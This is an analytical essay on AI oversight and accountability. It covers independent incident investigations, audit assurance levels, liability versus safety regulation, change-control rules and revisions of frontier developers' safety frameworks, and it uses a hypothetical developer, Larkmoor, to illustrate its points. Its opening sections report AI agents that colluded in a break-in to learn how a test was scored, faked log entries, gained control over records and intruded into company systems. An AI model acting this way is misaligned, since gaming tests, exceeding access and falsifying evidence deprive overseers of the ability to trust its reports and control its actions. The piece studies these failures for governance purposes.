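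The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The difference matters because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the break-in. OpenAI's understanding was also changing during those weeks, so the outside investigators may not deserve all the credit for the correction.

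### What the investigators could not settle

Some questions stayed open because the investigators could not fully trust the evidence. About 7% of the logs contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete them. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so. Nightly fingerprints of the messages, held by an outside custodian, would have helped to show whether agents had tampered with them.

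Other questions remained unanswered because the agreement excluded them. The investigators did not examine whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine the agents' use of similar channels since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

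The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, which is the most serious omission for anyone judging the company's processes. The outside report runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and explains a great deal about the agents, but it does not establish whether OpenAI's staff followed their incident procedure or whether the procedure was any good.

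For that, readers have to turn to OpenAI's own 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers the events before and after the attack. OpenAI says in the report that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication, and the agreement did not include checking its claims.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR sensibly opened its report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

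METR took no fee, but it admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the investigation's value. One argued against calling it independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite critics next time. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data.

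Both comments seem fair. The investigators were frank about the gaps in their evidence, and OpenAI gave them more than it had promised. But OpenAI also decided which dates and questions outsiders could examine, even though the accident was its own, and a more defensive company could have used the same power to hide its worst failures. More openness from OpenAI would not solve this problem at other companies, but a law could, by letting a public body set the scope of an investigation whenever an incident exceeds a certain severity.

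METR's own proposal is milder. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and study the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally carry out those studies, or at least review them. Larkmoor could go a little further by agreeing terms with an investigator before any incident, when this would be much easier than in the week after a break-in. The investigator would set the dates and questions, including how Larkmoor's staff responded. Larkmoor could remove secrets from the published report but could not edit its conclusions.

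### Outside reviews of risk reports

An outside reviewer can start before any accident happens, by checking the arguments in the reports that some developers write about the risks of their own models. METR did this for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

A review like this can be quick, because the developer has already assembled its case. A good reviewer can find errors in the reasoning, such as treating two safeguards as independent when both depend on the same assumption. False statements of fact are much harder to find, because the facts come from the developer.

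The reviewer can reduce this problem by identifying the few facts the conclusion depends on most and asking for the records behind them. Suppose Larkmoor reports that a monitor reads everything its coding agents do. The reviewer asks for two files, the job log and the monitor's log for one week. The job log lists 10,000 jobs, but the monitor's log covers only 9,400. Larkmoor then has to explain the 600 jobs missing from the monitor's log.

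Outsiders can also write their own risk reports. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A report covering several companies can show whether a fault is limited to one of them, which a reviewer inside a single company cannot easily judge.

### Four levels of assurance

A company can call itself "independently audited" whether an outsider spent a week reading its policies or six months searching its logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. Each level grades how much confidence an audit gives, which depends on what the auditor could see and what she had to take on trust.

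| Level | What the auditors can do | Where practice stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and speak mainly about a particular system | The best of present practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
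| 3 | Take much less for granted, and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Larkmoor has a rule that two people must approve any copy of the model weights. An auditor at the first level might read the rule and the approvals that Larkmoor sends her. At the second level, she would draw her own sample from the access log and interview engineers. At the third, she would test whether the logging software records every copy on every server. At the fourth, which nobody can yet offer, she would have to establish that Larkmoor has no hidden server with another copy of the weights.

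METR's investigation came fairly close to the second level of this scale on a narrow set of questions. The investigators read the agents' unredacted reasoning and questioned staff, which is deeper access than the first level suggests. But they looked at only one incident and said nothing about the rest of OpenAI. They also could not inspect the company's systems directly, and relied on its statements about how it had collected the data.

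The investigation also found that the agents at OpenAI had faked some of the records. The definition of the fourth level does not fully cover this problem, because it concerns deception by the company under audit, and a company can pass on faked records in good faith. An auditor of a frontier developer now has to consider whether the models could have altered the evidence, as well as whether the managers did.

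Brundage and colleagues argue that the higher the level an audit aims for, the more access auditors need. The kinds of access they list include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or let an AI system summarise it. METR's trouble with its reading agents is a reason to be careful with such summaries, especially if the company also chooses the model that writes them.

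Under the proposal, auditors should also be able to choose their own criteria instead of checking only what the company has selected. The company should get a chance to correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. By that standard, OpenAI's comments on factual points in METR's draft were proper, while its comments on emphasis and tone were at least questionable.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to be sceptical about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their account of present practice, because they place the best existing work, including some of their own, on the lowest of the four levels.

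The Illinois act does not set an assurance level, and neither does the White House accord, as far as its published terms show. An Illinois auditor could probably meet the act's requirements with level 1 or level 2 work. Her report must describe her method and the information she reviewed, so an informed reader can estimate the level, but most customers will not try. Larkmoor could specify levels in the audit contract and print them on the first page of the report. A customer would learn much more from "Level 2 for access to the weights and for release decisions, level 1 for everything else" than from "independently audited", and the next auditor would know what to examine more closely.

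## Dividing the work between certification and review

Few people can audit a frontier AI developer well, so a regulator has to choose what those auditors should examine before release and what can wait. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar choice between preventing accidents with safety rules that apply beforehand and preventing them with liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards.

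Liability differs from ex-post review in that a court acts only after someone suffers harm, while an auditor may find a fault before it hurts anyone. But both leave managers free to decide at the time of release, and influence that decision because somebody may examine it later. Review also produces much of the evidence a court needs.

### Knowledge, money, lawsuits and costs

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability has the advantage if a company understands its risks better than the authorities do, because the company can then choose the most suitable precautions itself. Regulation has the advantage if the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims might never sue. The last factor is the cost of running each system. Shavell finds that society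 broadly follows this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

Larkmoor knows far more than any regulator about its filters, its data and the pressure to release, and this advantage favours liability. But it may know less about its enemies than an intelligence service, which could know what groups want a biological weapon and what they are stuck on. Possibly neither side can foresee the risks of AI agents, in which case this factor favours neither tool.

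A provider's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose Larkmoor could pay at most $2 billion in compensation, and an epidemic that its model helped to cause would do $50 billion of damage. A precaution costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, it would save society $50 million a year but Larkmoor only $2 million, so the company would not buy it just to avoid lawsuits. Nobody can estimate such chances well, and Larkmoor's owners may also care about their reputations, but the gap is so wide that moderate errors in the figures would not close it.

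Some harms are more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. The parent in Lisbon has a copy of the conversation about fever syrup and could sue. An applicant whom the hiring tool ranked unfairly will probably never find out. If thieves attack a hospital with a stolen model, the hospital may not learn whose model it was. Good logs make lawsuits easier, but it is unclear how courts will divide responsibility between the company that trained a model and those that adapted or used it.

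Liability usually costs less to run, because courts do nothing until there is harm. If an outside review costs $300,000 and Larkmoor makes nine releases a year, reviewing all of them costs $2.7 million even in a year without accidents. Shavell (2012) discusses this advantage again in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage could disappear in AI, though, if experts have to argue for years about whether a model caused a death.

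Applied to Larkmoor, the four factors suggest roughly this division:

| Matter | When to check it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model weights | Mostly before | Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the damage could exceed what Larkmoor can pay |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly before | The same, and governments may know more about the attackers |
| Power to refuse a release or stop a model | Before, with drills afterwards | It changes slowly, so one check covers many releases |
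| Bias in the hiring tool | Both | Applicants rarely sue, but some bias appears only with real applicants |
| Wrong answers to users | Mostly after, with basic tests before | Users often notice, and Larkmoor can usually pay |
| Whether staff follow procedures under pressure | After | The records do not exist yet |

AI systems need some testing for wrong answers before release because a wrong answer can lead to a death, which money cannot fully compensate for. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone is inefficient where compensation is only partial, and that combining it with safety regulation may then be best.

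### Why a modest minimum can be enough

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argues that society generally does better with both regulation and liability than with either alone. A regulator with imperfect information sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for companies that can do little harm and too lax for those that can do a lot. Liability adjusts to the size of the harm, but it is too weak where victims do not sue or companies cannot pay. With both, the standard sets a minimum and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

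*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine regulation with liability, which holds even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, but the company has to choose its precautions without knowing how much care the court will demand.

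Let x be the amount of care, C(x) its cost, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the chance that a court finds x insufficient. The best level of care for society minimizes C(x) + A(x), but the company minimizes C(x) + A(x)R(x). Uncertainty about how a court will rule has two opposite effects on the company. It may escape paying for harm, so it has less reason to prevent it. But extra care lowers its chance of losing in court, which gives it a reason to take more. Companies take too little care when courts are very unpredictable and too much when courts are only slightly unpredictable.

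Suppose Larkmoor is deciding how many weeks of outside testing to do before a release, at $1 million a week. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would demand no outside testing, a 15% chance of two weeks, 15% of four and 20% of six. All costs in the table are in millions of dollars:

| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Larkmoor's expected cost, no legal minimum | With a two-week minimum | With a four-week minimum |
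|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 6.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | **4.5** | 6.9 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | **5.6** | 6.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6.0** |

Four weeks would be best for society. Without a legal minimum, Larkmoor chooses two weeks, because it would then pay for an accident only if the court required four or six, which has a 35% chance of happening. Its expected cost is 2 + 0.35 × 7, or about $4.5 million.

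Now a law sets a minimum of two weeks of testing. Larkmoor already tests for that long, but the law rules out the possibility that a court will demand no testing. The chances of a court demanding two, four or six weeks rise to 30%, 30% and 40%, and four weeks becomes Larkmoor's cheapest choice. A four-week minimum would lead Larkmoor to test for six weeks, which is more testing than the reduction in harm justifies.

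Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson therefore conclude that a safety standard should generally be lower when companies also face liability than when the standard works alone. According to the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), adding a standard helps when courts are very unpredictable, companies expect them to be lenient, or extra care is expensive. Otherwise, a standard can make companies that are already too careful even more careful.

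Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition, since courts have little precedent for how much testing of a model is enough. Kolstad and colleagues illustrate the same problem with genetic engineering, which was new at the time. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) had to add a premise, which they call mild, to complete the argument. The argument also assumes that the company never goes bankrupt, which is unrealistic for the worst AI accidents. A modest minimum therefore makes sense for wrong doses, but the security of model weights needs a much stricter one.

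### When a change reopens the assessment

An assessment before release covers only the system that the assessor saw, so the law needs a rule for later changes. The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to the Act's recitals, a system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

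Larkmoor can plan from the start to replace the model inside its hiring tool with each new release, and assess that plan. A replacement that follows the plan then does not require a new assessment. Larkmoor would need a new assessment if its engineers rewrote the software and the tool stopped keeping the logs that the Act requires, because that change affects compliance. It would also need one if it agreed to sell the tool to an employer for choosing whom to dismiss, because that changes the tool's purpose.

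Many changes are harder to classify. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of a respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight on new data for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays the same, so the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the new explanations are useless for talking to patients' families.

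Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements it is meant to meet and how well it meets them overall. This would make the hospital's dispute easier to settle, because accuracy would be only one of several requirements. Read literally, however, the test would also count a system as new when it improved. Regulators would do better to set a minimum score for each requirement.

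The provider in the example has sold the system to twelve institutions. If a review finds a fault in one hospital's copy, the authorities have to decide whether the finding applies to the other eleven copies, which may have changed in different ways. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for deciding this when the system is stand-alone, such as a hiring tool. Larkmoor could help by recording which version and settings each employer uses.

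Official guidance may settle some of these questions. The AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### Planning changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for foreseen changes, called a predetermined change control plan, with the application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

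According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use, and a change outside the plan still needs a new submission. Most changes to the plan itself also need one. Otherwise a manufacturer could get a narrow plan approved and widen it later.

Larkmoor could write a similar plan for its hiring tool:

| Part of the plan | Larkmoor's entry |
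|---|---|
| Change | Replace the model with Larkmoor's next release, up to nine times a year |
| Method | Run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past applications, and have someone outside the product team check the results |
| Limits | Accuracy no more than 1 percentage point below the version first assessed; the gap between men's and women's selection rates no more than 2 points |
| If the new version fails | Keep the old model |
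| Outside the plan | Judging video interviews, or choosing staff for dismissal |

Comparing each version with the one first assessed can reveal small losses that add up. If Larkmoor compared each version only with the previous one, its tool could lose half a point of accuracy at each of eight updates and pass every time, yet end the year 4 points worse. Ballard Spahr notes that the FDA's plans must include an assessment of the cumulative effect of changes as well as the effect of each one.

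Such a plan works less well in the EU when the provider assesses itself. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, but no outsider has to read Larkmoor's plan. Larkmoor could write "we may replace or retrain any component" and argue that it had foreseen every later change. An authority should reject that argument, because nobody can assess the effect of a change in advance if the plan does not describe it. The Commission's guidelines could prevent the dispute by requiring a test and a limit for every planned change.

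### The FDA's attempt to approve companies first

From 2017 to 2022, the FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot tested a system in which officials would first appraise how a company develops, tests and maintains its medical software. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each product, and officials would monitor the products in use. This is similar to licensing an AI developer instead of each model version.

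According to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), nine companies took part in the pilot. The FDA could not easily add a tenth, because federal agencies need special approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies. Officials tested the method on old applications, then on mock versions of new ones. Every real product still went through the ordinary review, so the pilot did not decide whether any product could go on sale.

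Very short and very long appraisals were the most useful to product reviewers. A reviewer could accept a plain statement that the company was precertified, or study a detailed report, but medium-length summaries left reviewers with more questions than answers. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about products.

Data on how a company's processes performed were more informative than its written procedures alone. The FDA identified 250 indicators and measures, covering subjects such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the old version). The most mature companies could give examples of when these measures had led them to change a product. An examiner could ask Larkmoor whether its removal rates for training data have ever led it to do the same.

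The FDA concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. It also found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

The FDA's pilot is weak evidence against approving companies before their products, because few products qualified and the FDA could not make the companies supply information beyond what the law already required. But even though these companies had volunteered, officials still wanted separate evidence about their riskier products. A licence for frontier AI developers should therefore come with product checks for the most dangerous capabilities.

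Approving the company first could still save a lot of work. Suppose a full review of one Larkmoor release takes 12 weeks of an expert's time, and eight of those weeks go to examining processes that all releases share. Nine full reviews in a year would take 108 weeks. If the regulator examined the shared processes only once that year, the total would fall to 8 + 9 × 4, or 44 weeks.

### How long a fault waits for a reviewer

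If Larkmoor keeps releasing a version every six weeks and has one review a year, the average delay between a fault appearing on a random date and the next review is 26 weeks, and about four more versions ship in that time. The delay is longer if the auditor starts only after the year has ended. If an audit of 2028 ends on 1 June 2029, the average delay between a fault and the report is about 48 weeks, long enough for eight more versions.

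Quarterly reviews would cut the average wait to six and a half weeks but require four times as many visits. A cheaper option is event-triggered review, in which a reviewer comes in immediately after a serious incident, a major release or a jump in complaints. Suppose 60% of faults reach a reviewer this way after an average of one week, and the rest wait an average of 26 weeks for the annual review. The average wait falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 26, or 11 weeks, and about two more versions ship in that time.

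Faults that set off no alarm, such as unfair rankings that applicants never see or a monitor that has stopped working, still go unnoticed until the annual review. The review should therefore concentrate on finding them. A reviewer who spends the visit going over known incidents will mostly learn what the company already knows.

Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with event-triggered reviews and continuous automated monitoring. They also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. For Larkmoor, the conditions might look like this:

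| Finding | Lapses when | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block dangerous biology answers | Staff change the biology filter, customers can retrain the model, or six months pass | Repeats the attack tests |
| Nobody copies the weights without two approvals | Larkmoor replaces the access system, or the log shows an unapproved copy | Tests a new sample |
| The chief risk officer can refuse a release | The officer leaves, or somebody overrules a refusal | Interviews the new officer and the board |

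An expiry condition stops customers from relying on old findings, though it does not find faults. Without one, a customer who reads in May that the biology filter works may still believe it in November, even though Larkmoor replaced the filter in June. Software could compare the fingerprint of the filter in use with the one in the audit report and mark the finding as lapsed on the day they differ.

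It is hard to decide which changes should make a finding lapse. Larkmoor adjusts its prompts every week, so a finding that lapsed with every adjustment would rarely be valid, and customers would learn to ignore the warning. If only "major" changes counted, Larkmoor could call every change minor. It seems best to tie each finding to the few components it depends on and to let the auditor choose them.

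Someone also has to deal with past decisions based on a finding that has since failed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", which links the evidence for a claim to the uses it permits and specifies what follows if the evidence fails. For example, an employer might treat a forecast that an applicant will leave soon as proof of laziness. If a review found no evidence for that reading, the employer would have to stop using the forecast that way and might have to reconsider the people it had rejected.

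### Proposals for combining the checks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

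The wait would add a check at a point where faults can pass from one model to another, as when Larkmoor's release 30 wrote faulty training data for release 32. It would help only if someone used the time to examine the model and had the power to extend the wait. The law would also have to define "much stronger", which is as hard as defining a substantial modification. To avoid the wait, a developer could divide one large improvement into five small ones unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

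Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit against compulsory assessments, as it does against licences, but it is less convincing against the wait, which would burden the leading developers, including Anthropic, the most.

Resident evaluators, who work inside a company all year, would notice faults sooner. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier companies, and that Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators in-house. Days before that commitment, Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it, so the Hungarian approach would be more dependable if it became law.

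Martino Lena's main objection is that evaluators with full access would still be applying the provider's own criteria. For example, when OpenAI tested what its Astra model could do, it counted a refusal to help as a success, on the assumption that the model was capable but unwilling. That was cautious, but another company could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer. Resident evaluators therefore need the right to set some of the tests. They may also become too friendly with the people they watch, which a regulator could limit by moving them to another company every year or two.

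A state could instead approve private bodies to verify developers. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the Attorney General approve such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection in injury lawsuits. Using private bodies would add reviewers without requiring the state to hire them all. But the bodies would compete for customers, and a developer could look for the most lenient one. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a body's accreditation, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

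Protection from lawsuits is harder to justify. Suppose the approved body requires two weeks of outside testing, and its certificate is a complete defence in court. Larkmoor would test for two weeks, spend $2 million and have no financial reason to do more. On the earlier figures, the total cost to society would be $9 million, compared with $8 million for four weeks of testing. The state could raise the requirement to four weeks, but it would have to know that four was the right number. A better rule would let Larkmoor show the certificate to a court as evidence of care, but leave the court free to decide that the company should have done more.

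## Revising the processes on a schedule

Nobody can know in advance whether outside testing needs two weeks or four, so a provider has to choose a length and correct it as results come in. The same is true of its safety thresholds, time limits and list of compulsory tests. But managers who can correct a rule can also weaken it when it gets in their way, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which they have done.

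### How often each regime requires a review

| Regime | Routine review | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois frontier law | Frontier AI framework, at least once a year | If the change is material, the developer publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice, safety framework | Every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate | The AI Office gets the new text within five business days |
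| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | The AI Office gets the update within five business days |
| EN 18286 (2025 draft) | At intervals the provider plans | The provider keeps written evidence of the change |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management review at planned intervals, a certifier's visit every year, renewal after three years | The provider tells the certifier about significant changes |

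The Illinois General Assembly's act lets a developer change its framework first and explain the change later. Larkmoor could cut its outside testing from 14 days to seven on 1 May, launch a model under the new rule on 8 May, and publish the change on 31 May, after customers had been using the less-tested model for three weeks. The act doesn't define a "material" change or require a comparison with the old text.

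The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to assess periodically whether its framework suits the models it expects to build over the next 12 months. The signatory also has to list each time it failed to follow the framework, and why. This list is particularly useful because a rule that staff keep breaking should be either enforced better or rewritten. Every update comes with a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

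Under the Code, a signatory can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. The exception in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A model that gained a web browser but no new skill would need an update under the Code but arguably not under OpenAI's version. This may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI also promises an update if new integrations materially increase risk. But a reviewer who checked only that both documents contain a six-month rule would miss the difference.

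An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the management system along with earlier findings, complaints and changes. It audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. Anthropic's certificate from January 2025 should therefore come up for renewal by January 2028. Larkmoor would release about 26 versions in three years, so the yearly audits matter more than the renewal. At renewal, a buyer should compare the new scope with the old one, because a company can keep its certificate while removing a troublesome team from the scope.

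### What should bring a review forward

An incident is the most obvious reason to review the processes before the yearly date. The draft European quality-management standard, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), requires a review when the investigation of a serious incident finds the system inadequate. That trigger is too narrow, because the provider usually runs the investigation and may conclude that its system was fine. Under the Code, near misses and incidents at other companies with similar models also trigger a review.

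When a competitor reports that a model has escaped, Larkmoor should look for the same weakness in its own systems that week. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A new capability should also trigger a review, preferably before the capability arrives. The Code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Larkmoor's score on biology problems rose from 29 to 38 between two releases, and the limit it set is 50. If the score keeps rising by nine points per release, it will reach 47 at the next release and 56 at the one after, about twelve weeks away. Larkmoor should therefore start work now on the safeguards for a model above 50.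 OpenAI had less warning with its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

Audit findings and changes in the law are easier to plan for. Each finding needs an owner and a due date, and someone should keep a calendar of legal deadlines, which can change, as the EU's deadlines for high-risk AI systems did.

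With this many triggers, Larkmoor could end up rewriting its rules every month. A trigger should therefore only start a review, and the reviewers can keep the rule as it is if somebody writes down why.

### Changing one rule at Larkmoor

After the auditor finds that one release got six days of outside testing instead of the promised 14, Larkmoor's head of product proposes seven days for every release.

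Larkmoor first collects the evidence. Since January 2028, outside testers have had the full 14 days on 12 releases and found 30 serious faults, 24 of them in the first week. The head of product argues that testers would catch 80% of the faults in half the time.

The proposal has to state which risks it raises and which it lowers. Based on past figures, this one would let about one more serious fault reach customers every two releases. It would also lower the risk that managers break the rule again, but only because the rule would require less of them.

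Someone who gains nothing from an earlier launch then challenges the proposal. Larkmoor chooses its chief audit executive, who may criticise the draft but not write it, since her team will have to audit the result. The outside testers can comment too, although shorter tests would reduce their fees. She sorts the same faults by type of release:

| Type of release | Releases | Faults found in days 1–7 | Faults found in days 8–14 |
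|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| New tool, new language or a jump in a dangerous capability | 4 | 15 | 5 |

The second week matters much more for the four larger releases. She also points out that one late fault in eight ordinary releases is very little evidence. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one in two.

The head of product revises the proposal, and the board's risk committee approves it. Larkmoor publishes the old and new texts side by side, with the effect of each change:

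| Subject | Old text | New text | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary releases | 14 days | 7 days | Higher |
| Larger releases | 14 days | 14 days | Unchanged |
| Languages | Not stated | English and at least four others | Lower |
| Who decides that a release is ordinary | – | Chief risk officer | Limits misuse of the shorter test |
| Who may shorten a test | Not stated | Only the chief risk officer, in writing | Lower |

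Larkmoor then tests the new rule before relying on it. For the next three ordinary releases, testers still get 14 days, but on day seven the chief risk officer writes down whether she would approve the launch at that point. If testers find something in the second week that would have changed her mind, the rule goes back to the committee. Three releases can't prove that seven days are enough, but they can expose practical problems, such as testers spending the first two days waiting for passwords.

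Larkmoor should also apply a looser rule only to releases whose testing starts after it has published the rule, while a stricter rule can apply at once. Managers then can't weaken a rule to help the launch they are working on. This would also close the 30-day gap in Illinois, but it would cause some delay when the old rule really was pointless.

OpenAI has a written procedure for changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, several named executives and the company's leadership may propose updates. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The procedure assigns roles clearly, but it does not require an independent challenge or a trial of the new rule. Putting lawyers in charge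 also risks making the framework's promises vaguer, because vaguer promises are often legally safer.

### Anthropic's changes to its scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy bases safeguards on what a model can do. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying a release if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities, and to testing for dangerous capabilities at least every three months.

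In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic lengthened that interval to six months. It disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and argued that more time would prevent rushed tests. The new rule was looser but probably reasonable, because a rushed test can underestimate a model's capabilities and the company admitted the breach when it changed the text.

The change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Protecting model weights from employees who need them for their work is very difficult, so the old standard may have been unrealistic. However, Anthropic could have changed it months earlier, when no release depended on the standard.

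Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it once stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. The risk reports give outsiders more information, but they do not replace a rule that could block a release.

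### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels. According to Fortune (2025), the company had promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Version 2, in April 2025, kept only two levels, High and Critical, and lets OpenAI sell a model with High capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked risks.

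OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company revised the framework to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and to strengthen the requirements for reducing them. Experts disagreed about the new version, and several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, found the new one clearer and much better on misaligned models inside the company. But it found that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

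Reviewers can judge a revision by applying the new text to past decisions. If some outcomes change, and every change is in the permissive direction, the revision loosened the rules, whatever reasons were given for it. The results are mixed for the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version limited a model's risk after safeguards, so a model with dangerous skills and strong filters might have passed under both versions. The second version is plainly looser on persuasion, because a model could no longer fail on that ground.

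Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that Version 2 also has a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, although OpenAI says it would do so cautiously. An auditor could not check such a decision from OpenAI's records alone, since it depends on what another company did. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements.

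### OpenAI's rewriting between August and November 2026

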